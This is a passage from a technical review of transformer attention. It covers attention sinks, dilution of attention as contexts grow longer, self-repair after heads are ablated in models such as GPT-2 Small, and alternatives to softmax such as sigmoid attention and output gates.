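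Dropping the first tokens did much less damage in Falcon and Pythia than in the Llama models. One reason may be how each model learns to use its sink. Xiao and colleagues trained an ordinary small model and another with a special sink token at the start of every text. Dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from about 18 to 28 in the ordinary model and from 18 to 1,235 in the model with the sink token.

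Fu and colleagues did the opposite experiment on two Qwen3 models. They kept the first token's key, so that it could still compete for attention, but set its value to zero. They did this first in every head, and then only in strong-sink heads, where the first token received more than 75 percent of the attention on average. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks and scores on one of them, MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

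| Model and test | Unchanged | Value zeroed in all heads | Value zeroed in strong-sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average | 70.4 | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.4 | 50.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 66.9 | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.1 | 74.7 | 79.1 |

In strong-sink heads, zeroing the first token's value did no harm, as the gate formula predicts. When it was zeroed in all heads, Qwen3-8B lost 25 points on MMLU, so Fu and colleagues' description of the loss as negligible is wrong for that model. In some of the heads with weaker sinks, the first token's value must contribute something that the model uses. The output of those heads includes more than a gated version of attention to the other tokens, so not every head's attention to the first token is wasted.

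Removing the first tokens' keys can thus ruin a model, while removing the first token's value from the heads that attend to it most has no noticeable effect. The three-key head shows the same pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different models and tests, and Xiao and colleagues removed keys and values together. A better experiment would mask the first token in only the strong-sink heads of Qwen3-8B, where zeroing its value is known to be harmless. Any loss of performance would then have to come from redistributed attention.

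## What longer contexts do to a head's effect

A head that finds the right token in a short text may not do so after someone adds a thousand words on another subject. Every added token enlarges the softmax denominator, so the right token's attention weight falls even if its score stays the same. How far it falls depends on how many tokens are added and how their scores compare with those of the tokens already there.

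### One token among many

Suppose one key's score is higher by $d$ than the scores of $n$ competitors, which are all equal. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n}$$

If $d$ stays fixed, doubling the number of competitors halves the key's odds, as *SharpDraft* (2026) points out. Solving for $d$ gives the advantage the key needs for a chosen weight:

$$d = \log n + \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Competitors | Weight with an advantage of 5 | Advantage needed for a weight of 0.6 |
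|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

To get half the attention, the key needs an advantage of $\log n$, because the second term is zero. The exponential of the advantage therefore has to grow as fast as the number of competitors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this case.

In the three-key head, adding 90 tokens with exponentials of 1 and values of zero raises the denominator from 10 to 100. The weights of the sink, A and B fall to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, keeping the same ratios to each other, and the output falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Raising the sink's exponential from 6 to 96 had the same effect on the output, because it also added 90 to the denominator.

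In practice, competing tokens have unequal scores, and those with the highest scores reduce the right token's weight most. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that if $m$ competitors score within $\Delta$ of the right token, its weight is at most $1/(1 + me^{-\Delta})$. If a constant fraction of the tokens score that close, the weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. A longer text is also more likely to contain a token that scores highly by chance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) analyses how this can cause failures.

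Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, illustrate the imbalance with scores of 9 for the right passage, 8 for a misleading one and 1 for an irrelevant one. If each passage is treated as a single key, the right one gets 97 percent of the attention among 100 irrelevant passages. Replacing ten of the irrelevant passages with misleading ones cuts this to 21 percent, and replacing the other 90 has a smaller effect, lowering it to 3 percent. They found a similar pattern in the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 128,000-token texts, where the first tenth of the replacements caused 58 percent of the total drop.

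### The same rule with less effect

Dilution can weaken a head's effect without changing which tokens it scores highest. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained one-head models on texts of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of positions before the last one. The models rotated queries and keys by position, as Llama does, so the effect of position on a score depended only on the distance between the two tokens.

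In every run and at every length up to 48 tokens, average attention peaked at the correct position, but the peak was lower in longer texts. When the target was the token just before the last one, its weight on the fitted curve fell from about 0.94 in a 12-token text to 0.54 in a 48-token text. Accuracy fell from 100 to 83 percent.

The head's effect on the output therefore changed with context length, even though its scoring rule stayed the same. "Attends to the previous token" accurately describes where this head attends at all of these lengths, but it doesn't specify how much of the previous token reaches the output.

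### How many tokens a model needs to keep

For pretrained models, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, measured how many tokens attention needs to preserve performance. At every query in every head and layer, they kept the $N$ largest attention weights and zeroed the rest. They define the effective attention set size as the smallest $N$ that keeps the increase in loss within a tolerance $\tau$:

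$$N^*_\tau = \min\{N \geq 1 : \Delta\mathcal{L}(N) \leq \tau\}$$

On 1,024-token passages of web text, seven of the nine models tested needed fewer than 40 tokens per query to keep the increase in loss within 5 percent. Llama 2 7B needed 85 and Gemma 7B needed 226. Keeping randomly chosen tokens instead raised the loss far more.

Mudarisov and colleagues scored the same final 128 tokens while extending the text before them from 256 to 2,048 tokens. The required set grew from 10 to 57 in Llama 3 8B, from 16 to 78 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 76 to 504 in Gemma 7B. However, the extra text also improved the models' predictions, so some of the additional tokens may themselves have been useful.

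A more direct study of competition used BABILong, a test that hides a simple fact in unrelated background text. Each question had six possible answers, all places such as the kitchen or the garden. The supporting fact stayed the same while the background grew from nothing to about 4,000 tokens.

Across four models, the number of other tokens that received at least as much attention as a supporting token rose 50-fold on average. The fact's share of the attention fell to 43.5% of its original value, and the proportion of its tokens that ranked among the 64 most attended fell by 64 percentage points.

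The probability that the average competitor outranked a supporting token fell from around 45 percent to around 20 percent, but there were about 110 times as many competitors, which accounts for the 50-fold increase. The probability may have fallen because the background resembled the question less than the rest of the original passage did, rather than because the heads became better at distinguishing supporting tokens from competitors.

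If all competing tokens had equal scores, a 110-fold increase in their number would have reduced attention to the fact far more than it did. Attention sinks may be one reason the loss was smaller. When a sink already dominates the softmax denominator, adding many low-scoring tokens can leave the denominator without much change.

The next table gives the set size needed to keep the average answer loss within 0.1 of the unrestricted model's. "Over 256" means that no tested size up to 256 was enough. For the last two columns, the researchers divided the kept weights by their total so that they again summed to one:

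| Model | No background | 1K tokens | 2K tokens | 4K tokens | No background, rescaled | 4K tokens, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 128 | 256 | 316 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 256 | over 256 | 760 | 32 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 64 | 256 | over 256 | 8 | 16 |

Qwen's required set only doubled, although the background pushed the fact about as far down its attention rankings as in the other models. A fall in rank evidently doesn't translate directly into a need for more tokens. Qwen's accuracy also dropped by 23 percentage points, the most of the four, so there was less correct behaviour for the kept tokens to preserve. But this can't fully explain the small increase, because Mistral's answer loss at 4K was nearly as high and its required set grew much more.

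### Zeroing against rescaling

Rescaling the kept weights gives the head the same weights as masking all the discarded keys. The difference from zeroing is the one we saw with a single key, now applied to a group. Let $M$ be the total weight of the kept keys, and let $\mu_K$ and $\mu_D$ be the weighted averages of the kept and discarded values. The original output minus the altered output is

$$e_{\text{zero}} = (1-M)\,\mu_D, \qquad e_{\text{rescale}} = (1-M)(\mu_D - \mu_K)$$

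Rescaling causes little error when the kept and discarded values are similar on average. If every token has the same value, a single rescaled key reproduces the output exactly. With zeroing instead, and equal weights, preserving 90 percent of the output would require keeping 90 percent of the tokens, so the required set would grow with the text even though the added tokens carried no new information.

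Gemma 7B seems close to this case. On web text, rescaling reduced its required set from 226 tokens to 7. On BABILong, its set grew almost twelvefold with zeroing and not at all with rescaling. Most of that growth therefore came from the need to preserve the size of the heads' outputs rather than from difficulty finding the fact. Competition may still have had some effect, since Gemma's rescaled set grew from 8 to 32 when Mudarisov and colleagues allowed a loss increase of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

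### Retrieval from a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested much longer texts. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 600 million parameters, to read a query and a collection of documents and produce the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

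On the MS MARCO search benchmark, the model went from answering nearly every query correctly to almost none. Gollapudi and colleagues looked for the cause in layer 19, where the model begins to settle on the first digit of the code:

| Documents | Correct answers | Queries where at least one head ranks the right document first | Size of the right document's contribution, relative to the layer's attention output | Right document's attention weight in six retrieval heads |
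|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 19% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 1% | 0.2% |

With 2,500 documents, at least one head still gave the right document the highest score for half the queries, but that document contributed little to the output. The total output shrank by only 36 percent between the smallest and largest collections because content from the wrong documents had replaced content from the right one.

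In the six retrieval heads, the odds of attending to the right document fell by a factor of about 2,800, and dilution explains only part of this drop. Having 20 times as many documents would account for a factor of 20 if the scores stayed comparable. The remaining factor of about 140 came from the right document's score falling relative to the others.

In BlockSearch, documents can't attend to one another and position numbers restart in each, so adding documents barely affects the right document's keys. Yet that document's highest score fell from 25.3 to 13.9, so the change must have come from the query, which attends to the entire collection in earlier layers. Dilution in those layers could therefore have changed the scores in layer 19.

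The competing documents changed as well. The 500-document collection consisted mostly of right answers to other queries, whereas the largest one included about 24 near misses for each query. A conventional retriever, which encodes each document separately and has no softmax competition between them, also fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent. Much of BlockSearch's decline therefore reflects a harder task, and the explanation based on attention is most needed for the gap between the retriever's 20.2 percent and BlockSearch's 0.2 percent.

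Two corrections nearly closed that gap. The first multiplies every score by $s\log N$, where $N$ is now the number of documents and $s$ is a learned number. If the right document originally leads typical competitors by $\Delta$, its weight becomes roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+N^{1-s\Delta}}$$

which doesn't shrink as $N$ grows if $s\Delta$ is at least 1. This raised accuracy on 10,000 documents to about 17 percent. The second correction used the attention scores in layer 16 to choose 256 documents and excluded the rest from later layers, which raised accuracy to 18.8 percent. Both together gave about 20 percent.

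Adding a learned sink raised accuracy only to 2.5 percent. A sink with no value vector scales every document's weight by the same factor, so it can't restore the right document's weight relative to the others.

The gain from excluding documents supports the competition account, but it has the same ambiguity as masking a key, because exclusion removes the wrong documents' content as well as their share of attention. Score scaling is better evidence because it leaves every document in place. Even so, the right document's weight in the retrieval heads rose only from 0.2 to 2 percent.

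### When added text changes the scores

Ordinary models don't separate documents as BlockSearch does, so added text can alter scores in more ways. It can change the keys and queries of later tokens, and text inserted between a key and a query increases the distance between them.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by inserting filler between the evidence and the question, then masking it. The filler couldn't receive any attention weight, but it still increased the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 21 percentage points.

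Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking the filler isn't a fair way to measure the effect of length. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. At 32,000 tokens, masking neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. Long masked stretches don't occur in training, so masking may have put the model outside its normal range. Du and colleagues showed that distance can do harm when the filler is masked, but not how much it does in ordinary text.

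Visible filler did lower accuracy when it resembled the evidence. When the filler consisted of statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Across five models, the attention remaining on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in loss, while text length explained 2 to 8 percent.

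Liu didn't intervene on attention, so these figures are correlations. Contradictory statements also make the question ambiguous. Even a reader with unlimited attention would have to guess which code was meant, so some of the loss has nothing to do with softmax. The finding that neutral filler did no harm is easier to interpret. It suggests that thousands of unrelated tokens need not weaken retrieval much if their scores are low enough.

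If adding text changes the ratio between a single head's weights on two original tokens, it has changed their scores. An unchanged ratio is weaker evidence that the scores stayed the same, since both may have shifted by the same amount relative to the new tokens' scores.

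## How intervening on one head changes others

Each head has its own softmax, so keys compete for attention within a head, but heads don't compete with one another. The heads in a layer also all read the residual stream before any of them adds to it. Removing one head therefore leaves the attention weights of the other heads in that layer unchanged. It can change attention only in later layers, which read a residual stream without that head's contribution.

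### Routes between heads

An earlier head can change a later head's queries, keys or values by writing to the residual stream. It can also change the stream's magnitude, and therefore the factor by which normalization rescales everything later components read.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found examples of the query, key and value routes in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. One of their test prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to Mary from the last position and copy the name to the output. Four earlier heads write information about John into the last position, which changes the name movers' queries and lowers their attention to John. When Wang and colleagues patched this path with information from sentences about unrelated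 names, the name movers' attention shifted from Mary towards the first "John".

In the key route, earlier heads record at the token after the first "John" that the previous token was "John". This changes the token's key and lets heads at the second "John" attend to it. In the value route, the four heads that redirect the name movers attend to the second "John" and copy what other heads have written there about the first.

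The query and key routes work through softmax, but the value route doesn't. In the three-key head:

| What an earlier head changes | Sink's weight | A's weight | B's weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A's value, from 1 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A's key, which doubles A's exponential | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| The query, which doubles A's exponential and raises B's from 1 to 8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

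The effect of changing A's value depends only on A's weight. A new query usually changes every score in the softmax. In the last row, A's score rises as much as when only A's key changes, but A gains no weight because B's score rises more.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, note that most earlier heads in GPT-2 Small write something into the queries or keys of each later head. To find the connections that matter, they split each attention score into 64 terms and discard the largest group of terms that together add nothing to the score. Usually 20 or fewer terms remain, often just two or three, and these generally lead back to a few earlier heads. However, the method explains one score at a time, so an earlier head that raised every key's score equally could seem important for each score without changing the attention weights.

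Many newer models also connect heads through grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so editing one shared key changes scores in four heads at once. Each head still has its own queries and its own softmax, so the same edit can raise a token's weight in one head and lower it in another. The four heads aren't competing, since extra attention in one takes nothing from the other three. To affect only one head, an experimenter can change the score after that head has combined the key with its own query.

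### Steering some heads and freezing the rest

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether heads in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another's attention. They gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". They looked for features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature at "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle and helped the relevant heads find the token.

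Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried the most information between the two positions, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and scaled this feature down in those heads' keys. They left the heads' values unchanged, so the edit directly changed only where these heads attended. With the feature removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and guessed generic names for aunts.

Kamath and colleagues suspected that they had to steer so many heads because other heads were compensating. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer might start. When they froze the attention of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many to produce the same effect.

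Freezing the unsteered heads' attention weights blocks only one way the intervention can affect the rest of the model. Those heads could still copy altered values, the feed-forward blocks could still respond, and normalization could still rescale the result. Because the two versions of the experiment differed only in whether those attention weights could change, changes in the weights must have made the extra heads necessary.

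The result doesn't show that attention accounted for half of the compensation, because heads differ in strength and the first half may produce nearly all of the effect if an experimenter starts with the strongest. Kamath and colleagues also report the finding only in a footnote, without figures for individual prompts, and leave a fuller study to future work.

### Earlier studies of self-repair

The compensation that Kamath and colleagues suspected is a form of self-repair, in which removing one component changes others in ways that partly restore the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found it when they removed all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences about other names. They measured the model's preference for Mary as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities.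 The difference fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over. They identified these heads by their direct effect on the logits, which doesn't show whether a head has started attending to Mary or attends as before but copies something different.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, one at a time, by replacing each layer's output with its outputs on other prompts. They tested this on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, later components restored about 70 percent of the loss in the top answer's logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When they removed the 23rd of the 32 layers, almost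 all of the response came from feed-forward blocks. These figures measure what each layer added to the logit, so they don't show whether any head attended to different tokens.

Intervening on earlier heads did change attention in one kind of later head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and the head attends to the earlier "love" and suppresses it. In the sentences about Mary and John, this head and a similar one suppress "Mary" because the name movers predict it. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, and the two heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads. When the researchers replaced what these heads received from the name movers with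 activity from unrelated sentences, the heads' attention no longer favoured "Mary". The average gap between their attention to the two names was 0.08 in one head and 0.0006 in the other.

The evidence about the backup heads is weaker. Their weights suggest that a name mover's output makes them attend less to the name it copies, so removing the name mover should let them attend to that name more. But most backups hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues edited the backups' queries to remove only the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts Mary, so something else in that output must affect them.

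Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models from several families read ordinary text. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. On average, normalization made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, because removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream and normalization then scales up what is left. A few feed-forward neurons made up for much of the rest by opposing the predicted token less than before.

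Rushing and Nanda focus on direct effects rather than attention patterns, but they also found self-repair in heads where attention weights could not have contributed to it. These were last-layer heads in Pythia models, which run the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after these heads.

### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. They propose that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation (the removal or replacement of a component's output) were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model, and that the ablation only releases this opposition.

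They asked versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from these core neurons by degrees instead of deleting it:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

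Here $a$ is the value assigned to the neuron, $m$ is the average of its normal values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its normal value on the partner statement minus its normal value on the current one. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the unmodified model. At 0 the neuron's value is the same for both statements, and at −1 it is the value the neuron normally takes on the partner statement.

Any fixed replacement value $v$ then gives a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which overshoots its value on the false one. If the two values are 5 and 4, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −9. Setting the same neuron to zero on every prompt therefore produces interventions of very different strengths, which could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda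 found.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component $r$ supported the correct verdict. They replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement, at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the correct answer's lead in logits fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, this contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

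The intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core neurons carry no information about the verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures the component's response to those neurons. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

For true statements, the contribution of one counterweight in Gemma follows a line against dose, with an intercept of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73. The contribution is about −1.06 in the unmodified model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1, so it changes from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

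Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later neurons and other directions, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because they had selected the directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the core neuron's output matched what the later component reads, a match they calculated from the model's weights alone.

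Lines fitted to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 percent of the component's range. This shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is straight, since a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements considerably better. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the law failed.

The core in these four models consists of feed-forward neurons, so the experiments provide little evidence about how one head affects another. To study this, Ahmad and colleagues returned to GPT-2 Small and the sentences about two names, and varied two of the three name movers. Ten of the other heads that earlier work had linked to this task sit in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope, −0.89,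 and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the other three heads, two barely responded and one had a curved response, apparently because it depended on the copy-suppression head. Its response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled that head along with the name movers.

Among these ten heads, the slope tended to be larger when a head's query weights matched the name movers' output more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.82. For key and value weights, the correlations were about −0.25, no stronger than chance. This suggests that name movers influence later heads mainly by changing where they attend, though ten heads is a small sample and the calculation doesn't measure attention itself. The count of seven isn't very robust either. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the measurements at a dose of 1, two of the later heads no longer passed the test, while one head that the change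 couldn't directly reach passed.

### Opposition or a response to damage

In one sense, Ahmad and colleagues' claim holds for any transformer. Removing a head changes the inputs of later components but not their equations, so each responds by a rule it already had. This is modularity in Pearl's sense. They also found in experiments that the response is usually gradual. A backup triggered by failure would stay inactive until the signal fell below some level and then switch on, but most of the components they tested don't behave like that.

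A component can respond gradually to a missing signal, and have a negative slope, without having opposed the right answer beforehand. The copy-suppression head did oppose it, but another of the seven counterweights is the third name mover, whose direct effect in the intact model favours the right name, as Wang and colleagues showed. This head was already sensitive to the other name movers, but it did not oppose "Mary". The same may be true of some backups, since four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the removal.

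Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of sentence to measure how much repair comes from copy-suppression heads. When they set the outputs of ten important name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL to zero, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the correct name's lead. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 logits of this, changes in all other heads and feed-forward blocks supplied 0.51, and normalization accounted for most of the rest. The copy-suppression heads had been subtracting only 0.41 logits, so weaker suppression could have restored at most that much. Some of the other components may be counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' sense, but Gupta and colleagues' totals don't show how many.

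Their comparison of Pythia models fits the standing-opposition account better. Copy suppression reduced the correct name's lead by 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model and by 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter one. When heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits were removed, the small model's output improved slightly, while the large model lost about 0.38 logits because it had less suppression to undo. Larger models don't always lose more, however. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing five induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of that ability, depending on the model. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium lost the least.

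A control experiment supports the claim that backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to damage in general. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how much more each one mattered after the three name movers were removed. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much their removal disrupted the model, that figure fell to 40 percent, no better than chance.

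Gong and colleagues nonetheless describe the backups as dormant, and prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if researchers examine each component only in the intact model. In practice, the best such method they tried ranked a backup above another head 67 percent of the time. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Ahmad and colleagues also have to disturb the name movers to measure a slope. Both imply that testing heads one at a time can mislead. Removing the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that interactions of this kind can arise among every pair and larger subset of components that researchers patch together.

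Ahmad and colleagues' single explanation, standing opposition, accounts well for copy suppression and may explain much of what the backups do, but it doesn't cover every case of self-repair. Normalization is the clearest exception. When a head in the last layer of a Pythia model is removed, normalization enlarges what remains, even though no later component has stopped opposing anything. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30 percent. But the two studies calculated different quantities, and replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar statement needn't shrink the residual stream as removing a head does.

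### How much runs through softmax

These studies don't give a single percentage for how much of the compensation comes from changes in attention. Attention clearly shifts in the copy-suppression heads, which account for 39 percent of the later heads' compensation in one task in one small model, but that total excludes compensation from normalization and feed-forward blocks. The experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that attention matters in a much more capable model, but doesn't measure how much. Changes in attention play no part in the repair of last-layer heads in Pythia, or in most of the response to removing Chinchilla's 23rd layer.

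The largest uncertainty is how much of the backup heads' repair comes from changes in their attention and how much from changes in the values they copy. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and kept the backups' outputs as they were before the removal, which sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. This shows that the backups do much of the repair, but fixing a head's whole output blocks both kinds of change, so the experiment can't separate them. Freezing only the backups' attention weights would separate them. Tanyel and Ayvaz did freeze later attention, but after copying whole internal states rather than removing heads, so their figure of 10 percent doesn't tell us how much of the backups' repair comes from attention.

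When a head's attention shifts, the effect on the output may not depend on competition between keys. Suppose a copy-suppression head gives Mary 0.5 of its attention, John 0.1 and a sink 0.4. Removing the name movers might shift 0.4 from Mary to the sink, leaving each name with 0.1, or shift 0.2 from Mary to John, leaving each name with 0.3. If the head suppresses both names equally strongly per unit of attention, its effect on the difference between their logits is zero in both cases. A head with sigmoid attention, where weights have no fixed total, could lower Mary's weight to 0.1 without raising any other weight. The evidence therefore shows that some of the dependence between heads comes from changes in attention weights, but not how much of it requires those weights to sum to one.

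## Attention mechanisms that weaken or remove the competition

Keys compete for attention because of the softmax formula, which developers can modify or replace. Some alternatives let a head output almost nothing without relying on a sink token. Others go further and make each key's weight independent of the other keys' scores.

### Four alternatives to softmax

A learned sink is an extra term in the softmax denominator:

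$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Training gives each head its own number $b$, which stays the same for every text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use this formula. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the formula lets attention ignore every token. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to Evan Miller's 2023 proposal to add 1 to the denominator, which is the same as fixing $b$ at zero.

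The learned sink acts like a sink token whose value vector is zero, but its score can't change with the query. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, gpt-oss discards the sink's share of the attention without rescaling the rest. Adding the same amount to every token's score therefore changes the weights, because it moves attention from the sink to the tokens.

An output gate keeps the softmax and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

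$$o = g\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad g = \sigma(x \cdot w)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised vector at the query's position, $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Some versions compute a separate gate for each coordinate of the output.

Sigmoid attention drops the shared denominator:

$$a_j = \sigma(s_j + b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j+b)}}$$

The softmax weight on key $j$ is the sigmoid of $s_j - L_j$, where $s_j$ is the key's score and $L_j$ is the log-sum-exp of the other keys' scores. Sigmoid attention replaces $L_j$ with the constant $-b$, so each key's score is compared with a fixed threshold instead of with the other keys' scores.

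ReLU attention uses the score itself when it is positive and zero otherwise, usually divided by the number of tokens $n$:

$$a_j = \frac{\max(0, s_j)}{n}$$

| Mechanism | Does raising one key's score lower another's weight? | Must the weights sum to one? | Can the head output nothing without a sink token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | Yes | Only if the values cancel |
| Learned sink | Yes | No, the sum is below one | Almost |
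| Output gate | Yes | Yes, before the gate | Almost |
| Sigmoid | No | No | Almost |
| ReLU | No | No | Yes, as Ran-Milo showed on the trigger task |

A learned sink or an output gate removes the need for a sink token, but the keys still compete. Sigmoid and ReLU attention remove both the need for a sink token and the competition. With sigmoid attention, the weights of tokens A and B for the same query can be set independently to any values between 0 and 1, even though they are computed from scores. Both weights can be 0.6, for example, which is impossible with a learned sink because the total can't exceed 1.

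The number of tokens can still affect the weights without competition. If $b$ or $n$ depends on the length of the text, adding tokens lowers every positive weight, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the new tokens' scores.

### The same head under each formula

Suppose we remove the sink token from the three-key head and set up each alternative so that A's value still counts for 0.3 and B's for 0.1. For the learned sink, $e^b$ is 6. For the output gate, the softmax weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the gate is 0.4. The output is 0.1 in every case, but the heads respond differently to changes in A:

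| Mechanism | Change in B's weight when A's score rises by 0.69 | Change in output from masking A | Change in output from zeroing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a sink token | −23% | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| Learned sink | −23% | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| Output gate | −43% | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Sigmoid or ReLU | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The choice between masking and zeroing matters a lot in softmax attention, but the two have the same effect in the sigmoid and ReLU heads if the experimenter doesn't adjust $b$ or $n$ for the missing token.

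The gated head, by contrast, has no sink to absorb the attention A loses, so all of it goes to B. The gate doesn't shrink to compensate, because it depends on the vector at the query's position rather than on the keys. Adding an output gate can therefore strengthen the competition between ordinary tokens.

An explicit gate also makes the head more modular by separating how much it outputs from where it attends. Gollapudi and colleagues prove that a learned sink is equivalent to ordinary softmax followed by a gate, but this implicit gate depends on every key's score. With an explicit gate, an experimenter can change a key's score without changing the gate, or change the gate without changing any attention weight.

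### Output gates in trained models

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants of attention. Its main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. In the ungated model, the first token received 46.7 percent of attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer. With a separate gate for each output coordinate, the average fell to 4.8 percent.

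The gate also reduced the extreme values that build up in the residual stream. Averaged over layers, the largest fell from 1,053 to 94. Changing the design of the gate showed which features mattered:

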